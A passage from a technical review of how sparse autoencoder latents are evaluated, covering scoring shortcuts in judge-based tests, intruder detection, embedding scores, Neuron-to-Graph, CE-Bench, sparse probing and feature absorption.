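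A similar shortcut can raise simulation scores. On Neuronpedia's 17-token passages, predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. In OpenAI's data for neurons in GPT-2 XL, the five passages with the strongest activations come first in the file. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it cannot have used this cue. But the result confirms that a predictor can achieve much of such a correlation just by telling strong passages from random ones.

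SAEBench avoids the marking problem because it uses detection. Most of its activating passages are also centered on the peak, but the judge sees them without marks, so it cannot apply the middle-token rule or the count rule.

### Whether the judges used the cues

An important weakness of the comparison with the judges is that Neuronpedia did not store which tokens it had marked. Chen reconstructed the marks from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had produced the runs. A wrong guess would change the positions of the marks in the negative passages. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks on 17 tokens would include the middle one about a fifth of the time, and the middle-token rule would score 0.880. That is still above the judges' average, but the rule would outscore the judges on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a significant majority. The count rule's score of 0.969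 is more secure because it does not depend on the positions.

The judges also showed little sign of following the middle-token cue. On the first 50 latents, Chen found 16 items per judge on which the cue gave the wrong answer. Eleven were activating passages without a mark in the middle, and each judge accepted nine or ten of these. The other five were negatives with a mark in the middle, and all three judges rejected all five. Sixteen items are too few to rule out some influence. The judges also tended to do better on latents where the count rule did better, which could mean that they used the count or that sharply defined latents are easier for both.

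A model trained on such data is more likely to exploit it. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a latent, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without explanations still reached 0.438. The model trained with explanations dropped to 0.193 when Chen tested it on ordinary text cut at random points.

The cues might matter less if they raised every latent's score by the same amount. To check whether they changed the ranking, Chen ran simulation on 49 latents with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored passages and 0.331 on ordinary text cut at random points. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, higher than the stored scores' correlation of 0.512 with the middle-token rule. By a criterion set in advance, this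 did not show that the cue had reordered the latents.

That test could have missed a moderate effect. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings that mixed the cue with the true scores, it detected a problem only once the cue's weight reached 0.6. The fall from 0.478 to 0.331 also doesn't isolate the cue's effect, because the ordinary passages were longer and included a larger share of random text.

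### Swapping the explanations

A more direct test of whether a judge uses the explanation is to give it another latent's explanation. The passages and marks stay the same, so a rule that ignores explanations keeps its score, while the score of a judge that relies on the explanation should fall to chance.

Shuffling the explanations did lower the scores of the judges that Chen tested. On ordinary text, Jev's simulation score fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.194 to 0.019. In a detection test on 50 of the GPT-2 latents, Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504. These models must have got most of their score from the explanations. The detection result is reassuring for benchmarks like SAEBench, although SAEBench uses a different judge.

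The same kind of swap can expose latents that are active too often. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to check predictions about clinical trials, scored latents, neurons and random directions on passages written to fit their names. These scores did not distinguish the latents from the other two, because the neurons and random directions were active on almost any text. On passages written for a different name, the neurons and random directions still scored 36 to 66%, while the latents scored 2 to 4%.

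Shuffling explanations between latents is an easy test to pass, because another latent's explanation is usually about an unrelated subject. A judge can reject that explanation and still accept one that is on the right subject but too broad. The test therefore shows whether the judge uses the text at all, but not whether a latent's own explanation is precise.

Chen recommends cutting passages at random points and reporting each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. On text cut this way, the middle-token rule's correlation fell to 0.003. For fuzzing, the marks in negative passages should follow the same pattern as those in activating passages. One way to do this is to copy the positions from a randomly chosen activating passage. A rule based only on the marks should then score no higher than 0.5 on average. Chen derived this limit mathematically but did not build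 such a test.

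## Scores that need no written explanation

Researchers have tried to make scores less dependent on language models by removing the written explanation, the judge, or both. The table shows where four of these methods still use a language model.

| Method | Explanation | What decides the score | Where a language model remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection | None | A judge, human or model | The judge |
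| Example embedding scoring | None | Similarity between vectors | The embedding model, and the judge whose scores selected its training data |
| Neuron-to-Graph | A token pattern | Pattern matching | A small helper model in the original version, none described in the version for SAEs |
| CE-Bench | None | A formula | The writer of the test stories, and the judge whose scores guided the formula |

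### Intruder detection

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) call a latent interpretable if a person can distinguish passages that activate it from passages that do not, even if no one can put the pattern into words. They adapted a test for topic models in which people look for the word that does not belong in a list.

Each trial uses four 32-token passages from the same tenth of the latent's activation distribution, plus an intruder that activates some other latent but not this one. The four passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has random tokens marked, as many as the average count in the other four, rounded down. The judge sees the five passages as a numbered list and picks the intruder. In the paper's illustration, the activating passages contain quantities such as "10 tons of wheat", and the intruder is about a dog walking.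 The latent's score is the judge's accuracy averaged over the ten activation levels, and guessing would score 20%.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 105 latents from SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. They were right 64% of the time overall and 78% on the strongest activations. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't recognize the intruder, they recognized it in 55% of trials. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

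Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same latents had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ 32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash did nearly as well, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.80. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 27% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.52, so the method still needs a capable judge. The human scores are imprecise because each comes from only 10 to 20 trials. A latent with a true accuracy of 64% will typically score about 12 points too high or too low.

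People mostly scored higher than the models. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that the models were not relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see. But both people and models could use cues in the marks. The random marks in the intruder may fall on words like "was" and "the", while those in the other four passages fall on related words. Chen found that marks gave away the answers in fuzzing, but did not test intruder detection. Matching the number of marks removes part of this cue, and some latents scored near 20%, which suggests that the marks alone do not usually reveal the intruder.

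Intruder detection shows whether a latent's activating passages have something recognizable in common, but not exactly what activates the latent. As in detection, randomly chosen non-activating passages rarely resemble the activating ones closely. If four passages contain "don't stop" and the intruder is about tax law, the judge will identify the intruder whether the latent is active on every "stop" or only after "don't". Intruder detection also doesn't produce labels, so someone looking for latents about deception would still need labels or another way to search.

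In a variant of the test, all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder does so at a different strength. When the intruder came from the weakest tenth of activations and the other four from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B identified it 51% of the time. It identified a strong passage among weak ones only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. This is probably because the judge picks the passage that fits the pattern least, rather than the one that differs from the other four. A strongly activating passage is probably the clearest example of the pattern, so the judge would seldom choose it. The 51% success rate also suggests that many latents do not respond to the same thing at every strength.

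### When a simple rule matches the judge

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, used intruder detection on a model that predicts protein structures. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given short stretches of protein instead of text, with the active amino acids marked, along with the protein's name and some database annotations. In 5,640 trials on 141 latents, it found the intruder 34.3% of the time, while a simple rule that compared only the marked amino acids found it 36.3% of the time. With a pass mark of 50%, 17 latents passed under the judge, and 16 of those also passed under the rule.

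A repeated amino acid is a real pattern, so the judge was not wrong to use it. But Jedryszek and Crook conclude that a good score is little evidence that the judge recognizes a protein's structure or function. They instructed the judge to start from the identity of the amino acids, which may have made it rely more on repetition. They recommend using intruders with the same amino acid marked as in the other examples, so that only the context differs.

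The equivalent for text would be an intruder with the same marked word in a different context. Without such intruders, a latent that is active only on the word "papers" should easily score well. Heap and colleagues found latents like this in untrained networks, so intruder detection would probably also give high scores to some SAEs trained on such networks.

The judge's settings can matter even more than its ability. Jedryszek and Crook first limited its answers to 16 tokens, and it was right 17% of the time on 20 control cases with a known amino acid. With a limit of 512 tokens, it was right 97% of the time. Accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt, from 85% to 97%. Without the controls, they could have mistaken the judge's failure for a lack of interpretable latents.

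### Example embedding scoring

To avoid the cost of a large judge, Paulo and Belrose also tried an embedding model, which turns each passage into a vector so that similar passages have similar vectors. They take a set of passages that activate the latent and a set that do not, plus one more passage of each kind, called a query. For the activating query q₊, they compute

Δ₊ = (average similarity of q₊ to the activating passages) − (average similarity of q₊ to the silent passages)

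The researchers compare passages by the cosine similarity of their vectors. For a query passage that activates the feature, they subtract its similarity to non-activating passages from its similarity to activating ones. For a query that does not activate the feature, they subtract the other way round. These differences will tend to be positive if activating passages have something in common that the vectors capture. The researchers repeat the comparison with many sets of passages and use the differences to compute an AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance.

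In the preprint of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), they used a general-purpose embedding model with 22 million parameters. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human intruder scores. They suspected that it did not understand the marks around active tokens. For the 2026 version, they fine-tuned a larger embedding model, with these results:

| Score | People, intruder detection | Model, intruder detection | Fuzzing | Detection |
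|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before fine-tuning | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Embedding, after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Model, intruder detection | 0.75 | – | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 | 0.78 | – | 0.64 |
| Detection | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 | – |

The fine-tuning reintroduced a language-model judge to select training data. Paulo and Belrose chose about 300 latents whose explanations the judge had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, then trained the embedding model to place passages that activate the same latent close together. The latents' activations, not the judge, determined which passages belonged together. But the training set contained only latents whose explanations had scored well, so the embedding model may be worse at recognizing other kinds of pattern.

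Fine-tuning raised the model's correlation with fuzzing scores by 0.37 and with people's judgments by 0.36. If the model had learned only the fuzzing judge's preferences, its agreement with people would probably have risen less. Learning to read the marks would explain both gains, because people and the judge also see them.

The paper is inconsistent about how well the embedding score agrees with people. Its results section reports that the score agrees with them as strongly as a language-model judge does, with a correlation of 0.78 for the score and 0.75 for the judge. Its conclusion still describes the score's agreement as lower, as it was in the preprint. With 105 latents, the difference is too small to matter, since the 95% range for a correlation of 0.75 is about 0.65 to 0.82. The choice of judge may matter more, because Claude's scores reached 0.83.

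The table also gives little evidence that removing the explanation brings scores closer to human judgment. Fuzzing uses an explanation, and its scores agree with the human intruder scores about as well as those of the two explanation-free methods do. Detection scores agree much less, and detection is the only one of these methods that does not mark tokens. Whether the judge can see where a latent is active may therefore matter more than whether it has an explanation.

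### Neuron-to-Graph

A method can also use an explanation without a judge if a program can apply the explanation to text. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) did this for individual neurons by turning strongly activating passages into token patterns. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to SAE latents.

Suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on the last word of "They were tired but they don't stop". The program looks for the shortest ending that still gives at least half of that activation. If "stop" alone gives 2 and "don't stop" gives 9, it keeps "don't stop". It then replaces each token in turn with a padding token. If the latent stays active, that position becomes a wildcard, which any token can fill. The program also checks whether the latent depends on the pattern's position in the text. It repeats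 the procedure for up to 16 randomly chosen activations and combines the results into one explanation.

Gao and colleagues score the explanation by precision and recall, counting each match as a prediction that the latent is active. They estimate recall on up to 16 further activations. In the example, the pattern correctly does not match "bus stop", which helps its precision. But unless one of the passages used to build it contained "won't stop", it also fails to match that phrase, which lowers its recall.

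This procedure needs no judge, because the pattern either matches a text or does not. Foote and colleagues used a small language model, DistilBERT, to suggest substitutes for important tokens, such as "won't" for "don't", and kept a substitute only if the neuron stayed active. Gao and colleagues do not mention this substitution step in their version.

Low cost was part of the appeal. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision, which they considered a weakness of OpenAI's simulation score, but doing so with GPT-4 was too expensive. Foote and colleagues had built patterns for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model in about 48 hours on one modest GPU.

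Token patterns do not describe meaning well. A latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages would need a separate pattern for each way of referring to the bridge. A low score might therefore mean that the latent has no clear meaning, or that its meaning can be expressed in many ways. Foote and colleagues found that their patterns worked less well in later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.68 in the first layer to 0.37 in the last. A simple list of activating tokens scored lower, falling from 0.53 to 0.27.

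Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent active in passages about pranks and puns, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. Another latent, active on digits in timestamps and codes, scored close to 0.05 on both measures. A person might easily describe the second latent, but a few exact token sequences cannot cover the many ways digits can appear.

The scores can favor SAEs with simpler latents. For GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that patterns generally worked best for SAEs with many latents, few of them active at a time. But the sparser SAEs did worse on two of the paper's other measures, which tested for known concepts and for narrow effects on the output. Some of the densest SAEs also scored well, because a latent that is active almost everywhere is trivial to predict.

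Gao and colleagues also replaced the latents' activations in the model with values predicted from the token patterns. With the best SAEs, GPT-2 small still predicted text better than a model that uses only the previous token. But the replacement lost most of what the SAE's ordinary reconstruction contributed, so token patterns explain only a small part of the information in the latents.

### CE-Bench

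Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) describe their benchmark, *CE-Bench*, as "fully LLM-free". It scores an SAE by how its latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories. For each of 1,000 subjects, GPT-4.1 described an extreme form of the subject and then its opposite, and wrote a story from each description. It did this five times per subject, producing 5,000 pairs. For "computer", one story is about the all-powerful Apex Computer and the other is about the useless Null Device.

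The benchmark averages each latent's activation over the tokens of each story. If V₁ and V₂ are the two lists of averages, and M is the average of V₁ + V₂ over all 5,000 pairs, it computes

C = |V₁ − V₂|

D = |(V₁ + V₂) − M|

score = max(C) + max(D) − 0.25 S

The contrastive score is the maximum of C, and it is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The independence score is the maximum of D, and it is high if some latent responds to this subject very differently from usual. For example, a latent that averages 4 on one story and 1 on the other, with a value of 2 in M, has a C of 3 and a D of 3. The last term, S, is a sparsity penalty that, despite its name, appears to be higher when more latents are active.

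Gulko and colleagues also rescale C and D to run from 0 to 1, but do not specify which values they compare to find the minimum and maximum. If they compared the latents within one story pair, the maximum would be 1 for every SAE and the score would be useless. Their worked example has a contrastive score of 109 and an independence score of 196, both above 1, so the published description does not fully match the numbers.

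The benchmark runs without a language-model judge, but GPT-4.1's writing still affects the result. Gulko and colleagues acknowledge that its style may bias the scores and that the stories cover a narrow range of text. The prompts also ask GPT-4.1 for the subject in its "high, extreme form" and tell it not to name the subject when describing the opposite. A latent that responds to the word "computer", or to enthusiastic prose in general, could therefore separate the two stories without representing the intended contrast.

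### Agreement with a judged score

CE-Bench's formula also depends on SAEBench's automated interpretability scores, which come from a language-model judge. Gulko and colleagues treated these scores as the "ground truth" for 48 SAEs and tried different weights for the sparsity penalty. The Spearman correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.55 without the penalty, 0.68 with a weight of 1, and 0.71 with a weight of 0.25, which they adopted. They report the 0.71 as evidence that CE-Bench works, but it comes from the same 48 SAEs they used to choose the weight. They had 45 other SAEs, but no SAEBench scores for them to compare against.

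Tuning one weight on 48 SAEs probably did not inflate the correlation much. The larger problem is that agreement with a judged score cannot show independence from the judge. Suppose that each SAE's judged score is the sum of its true interpretability and the judge's bias, and that these two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. A perfect measure of interpretability and a measure of only the judge's bias would then both have a correlation of 0.71 with the judged score. (CE-Bench's figure is also 0.71, by coincidence.) Choosing the formula that agrees best with the judge therefore favors one that reproduces the judge's bias as well as true interpretability.

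The sparsity penalty may reflect such a bias. The floor of SAEBench's test varies with L0, so its scores may partly reflect sparsity for reasons unrelated to interpretability. If so, adding sparsity to CE-Bench's formula would improve its agreement with SAEBench without improving the measurement. It would be useful to know how well sparsity alone predicts SAEBench's scores, but Gulko and colleagues do not report this.

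Showing that CE-Bench measures interpretability would require evidence that doesn't come from a language-model judge, such as human ratings or tests on artificial data with known features. Gulko and colleagues chose CE-Bench's penalty by how well the resulting scores agreed with SAEBench's rankings, which is a form of supervision, although they write that CE-Bench approximates those rankings "with no supervision".

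### Why one responsive latent is not enough

In CE-Bench, Gulko and colleagues assume that an SAE is interpretable if one of its latents responds very differently to two contrasting stories about the same subject. They argue that this latent is the most likely to represent the difference between the stories. They also expect latents for the subject to stay stable across both stories, but the contrastive score does not measure this because it uses only the latent that changes most.

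Because each score takes the maximum over latents, at most two latents determine the result for each pair. Over 5,000 pairs, that is at most 10,000 latents, or about 15% of an SAE with 65,000, and probably far fewer if the same latents respond to many pairs. The remaining latents could be meaningless without lowering either maximum. The latents that determine the scores may also be hard to interpret. For example, a latent that responds to computers, cheerful writing and several unrelated things could still have the largest difference on a story about computers.

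Wider SAEs also have more chances to produce a large value by luck. If the latents' differences were only normally distributed noise, the largest of 4,000 would be about 3.8 standard deviations from zero on average, and the largest of 65,000 about 4.4. Gulko and colleagues found that wider SAEs scored higher and took this as evidence that they separate concepts better. That may be true, but we would expect some increase even if the extra latents were useless.

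Gulko and colleagues' main evidence for using the maximum is again agreement with SAEBench. Averaging over all latents instead gave a correlation of 0.58, and counting latents with unusual values gave 0.19. But SAEBench averages its judged scores over a random sample of latents, while CE-Bench uses only the most responsive ones. The two could agree because good SAEs have both readable latents and strongly responsive ones, or because both scores vary with width and sparsity. Gulko and colleagues recommend CE-Bench as a quick filter during development, with other metrics for the final evaluation. They could check it even for that purpose by comparing SAEs of the same width and sparsity, since differences in width or sparsity could not then produce the agreement.

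## Tests against labelled data

Researchers can test an SAE without a language-model judge if their texts already have labels. For example, if a set of biographies is labelled by profession, a program can check whether any latent is active on nurses' biographies and inactive on the rest. The test gives an accuracy and doesn't require an explanation of the latent. Sparse probing uses such labels to test whether an SAE has a latent for a concept. The feature absorption test starts with such a latent and looks for cases where the concept is present but the latent is inactive.

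### Sparse probing

A probe usually reads a concept from the whole activation vector. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted the probe to at most k neurons to see how narrowly a network localizes a concept. They tested more than 100 concepts in seven Pythia models. Gao and colleagues adapted the method to SAEs, and SAEBench also uses it.

To choose the latents, the researcher compares each latent's average activation on texts that have the concept with its average on texts that do not:

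difference = | average with the concept − average without it |

The probe is a logistic regression on the k latents whose mean activations differ most between texts with the concept and texts without it. Suppose the concept is "written in French". One latent averages 3.0 on French texts and 0.1 on the others, a difference of 2.9. Another is active on all texts and averages 8.0 on French texts and 7.5 on the others, a difference of only 0.5. With k = 1, the probe uses the first latent, and training amounts to finding the activation above which a text counts as French.

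Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule for SAEBench because it is fast and, in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, did about as well as more complex ones. It can pick the wrong latent because it doesn't account for how much the activations vary. It ranks a latent whose average rises from 30 to 40, with a lot of overlap between the two groups of texts, above one whose average rises from 0 to 1 and separates them perfectly. An SAE may therefore have a better latent for a concept than its score suggests.

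The value of k matters because a probe on many latents can do well by combining fragments of a concept, even if none of the latents makes sense alone. With k = 1, the concept has to be readable from a single latent, which is what researchers want from an SAE. But requiring a single latent can be too strict. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one latent for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a lowercase one. Each is easy to understand, but a probe for "starts with L" needs both. SAEBench computes scores for k = 1, 2 and 5 and focuses on k = 1.

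A high score at k = 1 still does not establish what the latent means, because a probe can only separate a concept from the alternatives in the dataset. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. A latent for politics in general will score well if the other texts are names of people who are not politicians, and a latent for people will score well if they are random words. Averaging over a text causes a similar problem, since a latent for French nouns would look like a latent for French.

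SAEBench draws its 35 tasks from five datasets, including Bias in Bios for professions and Europarl for languages. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all cut to 128 tokens. The benchmark averages each latent's activation over the text. For code, it drops the first 150 characters so that license notices don't reveal the programming language.

Every SAE in the benchmark clearly beat a probe on the best single activation entry, which scored 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Korznikov and colleagues' SAE with random decoder directions also scored above 0.65. The SAEs scored close together, so the test is weak evidence of which design is best. Matryoshka SAEs did best at the usual levels of sparsity, but wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored highest at k = 1, and ReLU was the worst design at reconstruction. The SAEs' lead over principal component analysis grew considerably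 between k = 1 and k = 5, which suggests that many concepts are spread over a few latents. Chanin found that rerunning the test on the same SAE barely changes the score.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

SAEBench compares SAEs with each other. Someone who wants to detect a concept would learn more from comparing an SAE with an ordinary probe on the activations. An SAE computes its latents from those activations, so it cannot add information, but it could make the information easier to find. If one latent stands for the concept, a probe on the latents should need fewer examples and be less affected by wrong labels.

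In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no datasets, with tasks ranging from judging whether an athlete plays basketball to judging whether one sentence implies another. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents at the last token of each text. They were compared with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression and small neural networks, trained on the activations themselves.

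The main comparison simulates someone choosing a method. For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

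That was the setting in which SAEs had least to offer, so the researchers made the task harder:

- They reduced the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of examples with the concept from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested the probes on text that differed from the training data, such as translations.

On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The ordinary probes did better in direct comparisons, which left out the selection step. The core results were the same on Llama-3.1-8B, though the researchers did not repeat the test on altered text with that model.

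An SAE probe that works in one language can fail in another. A single latent detected the phrase "living room" in English texts with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French versions of them. When the researchers gave the SAE translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was much more active on the English than on any translation, and did not activate on the French. The English test data could not have revealed that this was a latent for the English phrase.

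Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a synthetic dataset about bioweapons. Kantamneni and colleagues think a weak baseline may explain it. Anthropic took each latent's maximum over all the tokens of a text, and did the same with each activation entry for the ordinary probe. This suits latents, but single activation entries rarely mean anything, so their maxima are not very informative. On 60 of the datasets, SAE probes that used maxima beat an ordinary last-token probe 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. Once the ordinary probe could also learn which tokens to attend to, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%.

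The researchers also compared eight SAE designs from October 2023 to December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Better reconstruction had not clearly made SAEs better at finding concepts.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported a negative result on probing for harmful intent. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, write that the team decided to deprioritise SAE research, and connect the decision to the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues and of AxBench. People hope to use interpretability for tasks like detecting harmful intent, so a failure there matters more in practice than one on news topics. Researchers also know this concept in advance and can collect examples of it, which is all an ordinary probe needs.

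These results are strong evidence against using current SAEs as general-purpose detectors, but weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the right components. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. An ordinary probe can use any direction in the activation space, while an SAE probe can use only the information that remains after compression.

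### Where the labels come from

Karvonen and colleagues do not say who labelled SAEBench's five datasets. Most of the labels seem to be facts that came with the text, so a language model probably had little to do with them. Many of the 113 datasets come from databases and older collections of human judgments, but at least two contain machine-written text because the task is to tell it from human writing. Their labels record whether a person or a machine wrote each text, so they need no judge. A third dataset, on toxicity, comes from conversations between users and AI systems and may also contain machine-written text.

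In one experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues used language models to supply the labels treated as correct. A latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences often did not match the labels in CoLA, a standard collection of sentences marked as acceptable or not. The researchers had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B vote on 1,000 of the sentences. The majority vote differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them, compared with 13% when CoLA's creators asked native speakers. Some of CoLA's labels are plainly wrong, such as the one marking "He will can go" as acceptable, but the gap between 13% and 25% suggests that the language models also made some errors.

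On the sentences where the vote and CoLA disagreed, the latent was the most accurate, followed by an SAE probe with 128 latents and then an ordinary probe. This comparison favors classifiers that fit CoLA poorly, so it is weak evidence for SAEs. With only two possible answers, a classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would score zero on these sentences, and a coin toss would score 50%. On the whole test set, all three had about the same accuracy.

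Labelled data can also expose faults in language-model labels. For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best single latent among the 128 with the largest differences, and had GPT-4o describe it. Some of the results were:

| Task | AUROC of the latent | GPT-4o's description, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Text contains "living room" | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
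| Place is in Italy | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| News topic, three tasks | 0.988 to 0.991 | Mathematical or programming notation |
| Athlete plays basketball | 0.943 | Basketball teams and players |
| Text is by ChatGPT-3.5, not a person | 0.816 | Statistical or numerical data |
| Headline is from the Obama years | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

The description of the Italian latent is probably wrong or incomplete, because a latent for researchers' names should not pick out places in Italy so well. A search of the descriptions for "Italy" would miss the latent.

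Other rows show faults in the datasets that let a latent score well for the wrong reason, even with no language model as judge. A single latent separated all three news topics, which Kantamneni and colleagues attribute to the length of the texts. They took these tasks from SAEBench, which averages over tokens instead of reading only the last one. The same shortcut may therefore not work in SAEBench, but the finding is a reason to check. The latent that detected ChatGPT's writing is active mainly on periods and other punctuation, and the machine-written texts more often ended in a period, while the human ones more often ended in a space.

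### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Sparse probing measures how well a latent matches a concept overall. Feature absorption is one way a latent that seems to match can fail. It happens when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S".

Suppose the model has a direction f₁ for "starts with S" and a direction f₂ for what is specific to the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The model's activation is f₁ on "sun" and f₁ + f₂ on "short". A readable SAE would have one latent for each direction. On "short", both latents would have an activation of 1, for a total of 2.

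The SAE can do the same job with less activity. It can change the "short" latent so that it writes f₁ + f₂ by itself, and keep the "starts with S" latent silent on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the total activation is 1. Chanin and colleagues prove that the training loss favors this. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The two latents' average contribution to the sparsity term is then

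p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. Reconstruction is perfect for every δ, so any increase in δ lowers the loss. If "short" accounts for 5% of the inputs and other words with S for 20%, complete absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25.

The proof lets the "short" latent's direction grow longer as it takes on f₁, but in practice researchers usually fix the length. The latent's activation must then be √2 (about 1.41) to write f₁ + f₂. This is still less than 2, so the incentive remains, but it is smaller because the penalty falls to 0.27 instead of 0.25.

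Chanin and colleagues saw the same thing in small experiments. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the general feature's latent did not activate wherever the specific feature was present. If the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67. A BatchTopK SAE has no penalty on activations, but it also absorbed features, because it can use only a limited number of latents and leaving one inactive makes room for another.

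In layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 of a 16,000-latent SAE looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, does. The direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it contributes roughly as much of the S direction.

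To check that the model uses this contribution, the researchers prompted it to name the first letter of "short". Ablating latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the S direction from latent 1085 and ablated the latent again, the effect disappeared.

A language-model judge would probably not detect the gap. An explainer would label latent 6510 "words starting with S". Nearly every 128-token passage contains a word starting with S that does activate the latent, so a detection test would not reveal the exception. Fuzzing would probably miss it too, because the correct marks never fall on "short". Simulation could reveal the gap, but only if "short" appeared in the test text. In safety uses, such as tracking deception, a latent's unexpected failure to activate could matter more than a vague label.

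### Two ways to measure absorption

Chanin and colleagues' test uses tokens made up of English letters. They train an ordinary probe for each first letter, then use sparse probing to find the main latent or latents for that letter. If adding another latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as a main latent too, so that a harmless split into capital and lowercase L is not counted as a fault. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but none of the main latents activates on.

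A silent latent is not enough to show absorption, because the SAE may simply have lost the information. The researchers therefore estimate what happens to the model's answer when they ablate each latent. A token counts as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025 and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0. The effect is measured on the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. The absorption rate is

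cases of absorption / tokens that the probe classifies correctly

This rate is probably too low because it leaves out tokens where the main latent is weakly active and tokens where several latents together represent the first letter. It also cannot be measured in the later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the original word no longer has an effect.

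SAEBench drops the ablation and measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. A latent's contribution is its activation a multiplied by d·p, where d is the latent's direction and p is the probe's, both of length 1. The benchmark scores a token if the probe classifies it correctly and the main latents contribute less than the full activation vector contains of that direction. The score is

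absorption = A / (A + M)

where M is the total contribution of the main latents and A that of the other latents that point the same way. Every other token that the probe classifies correctly scores zero, and the benchmark averages over them all.

If a token's activation vector has 5 units of the "starts with S" direction, with 2 from the main latent and 3 from absorbing latents, the token's score is 3/5, or 0.6. If nine other tokens are unaffected, the average over all ten is 0.06. SAEBench would show this as 0.94, because it subtracts the score from 1 so that higher is better. The rate would be zero under Chanin and colleagues' original test, because the main latent is still active on all ten tokens.

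The newer score works at every layer and captures partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbed information. It may also overcount absorption. The formula allows for thresholds on how closely an absorbing latent must match the probe and how much it must contribute, but Karvonen and colleagues list settings that switch both off. Any active latent that happens to overlap slightly with the probe's direction can then add to A. If these chance overlaps dominated the score, SAEs with more active latents should score worse, but they score better, so the score must mostly reflect something else.

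### Results by design and width

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. This fits the theory, since a wider SAE has more room for latents for single words, and a sparser one benefits more from silencing a general latent.

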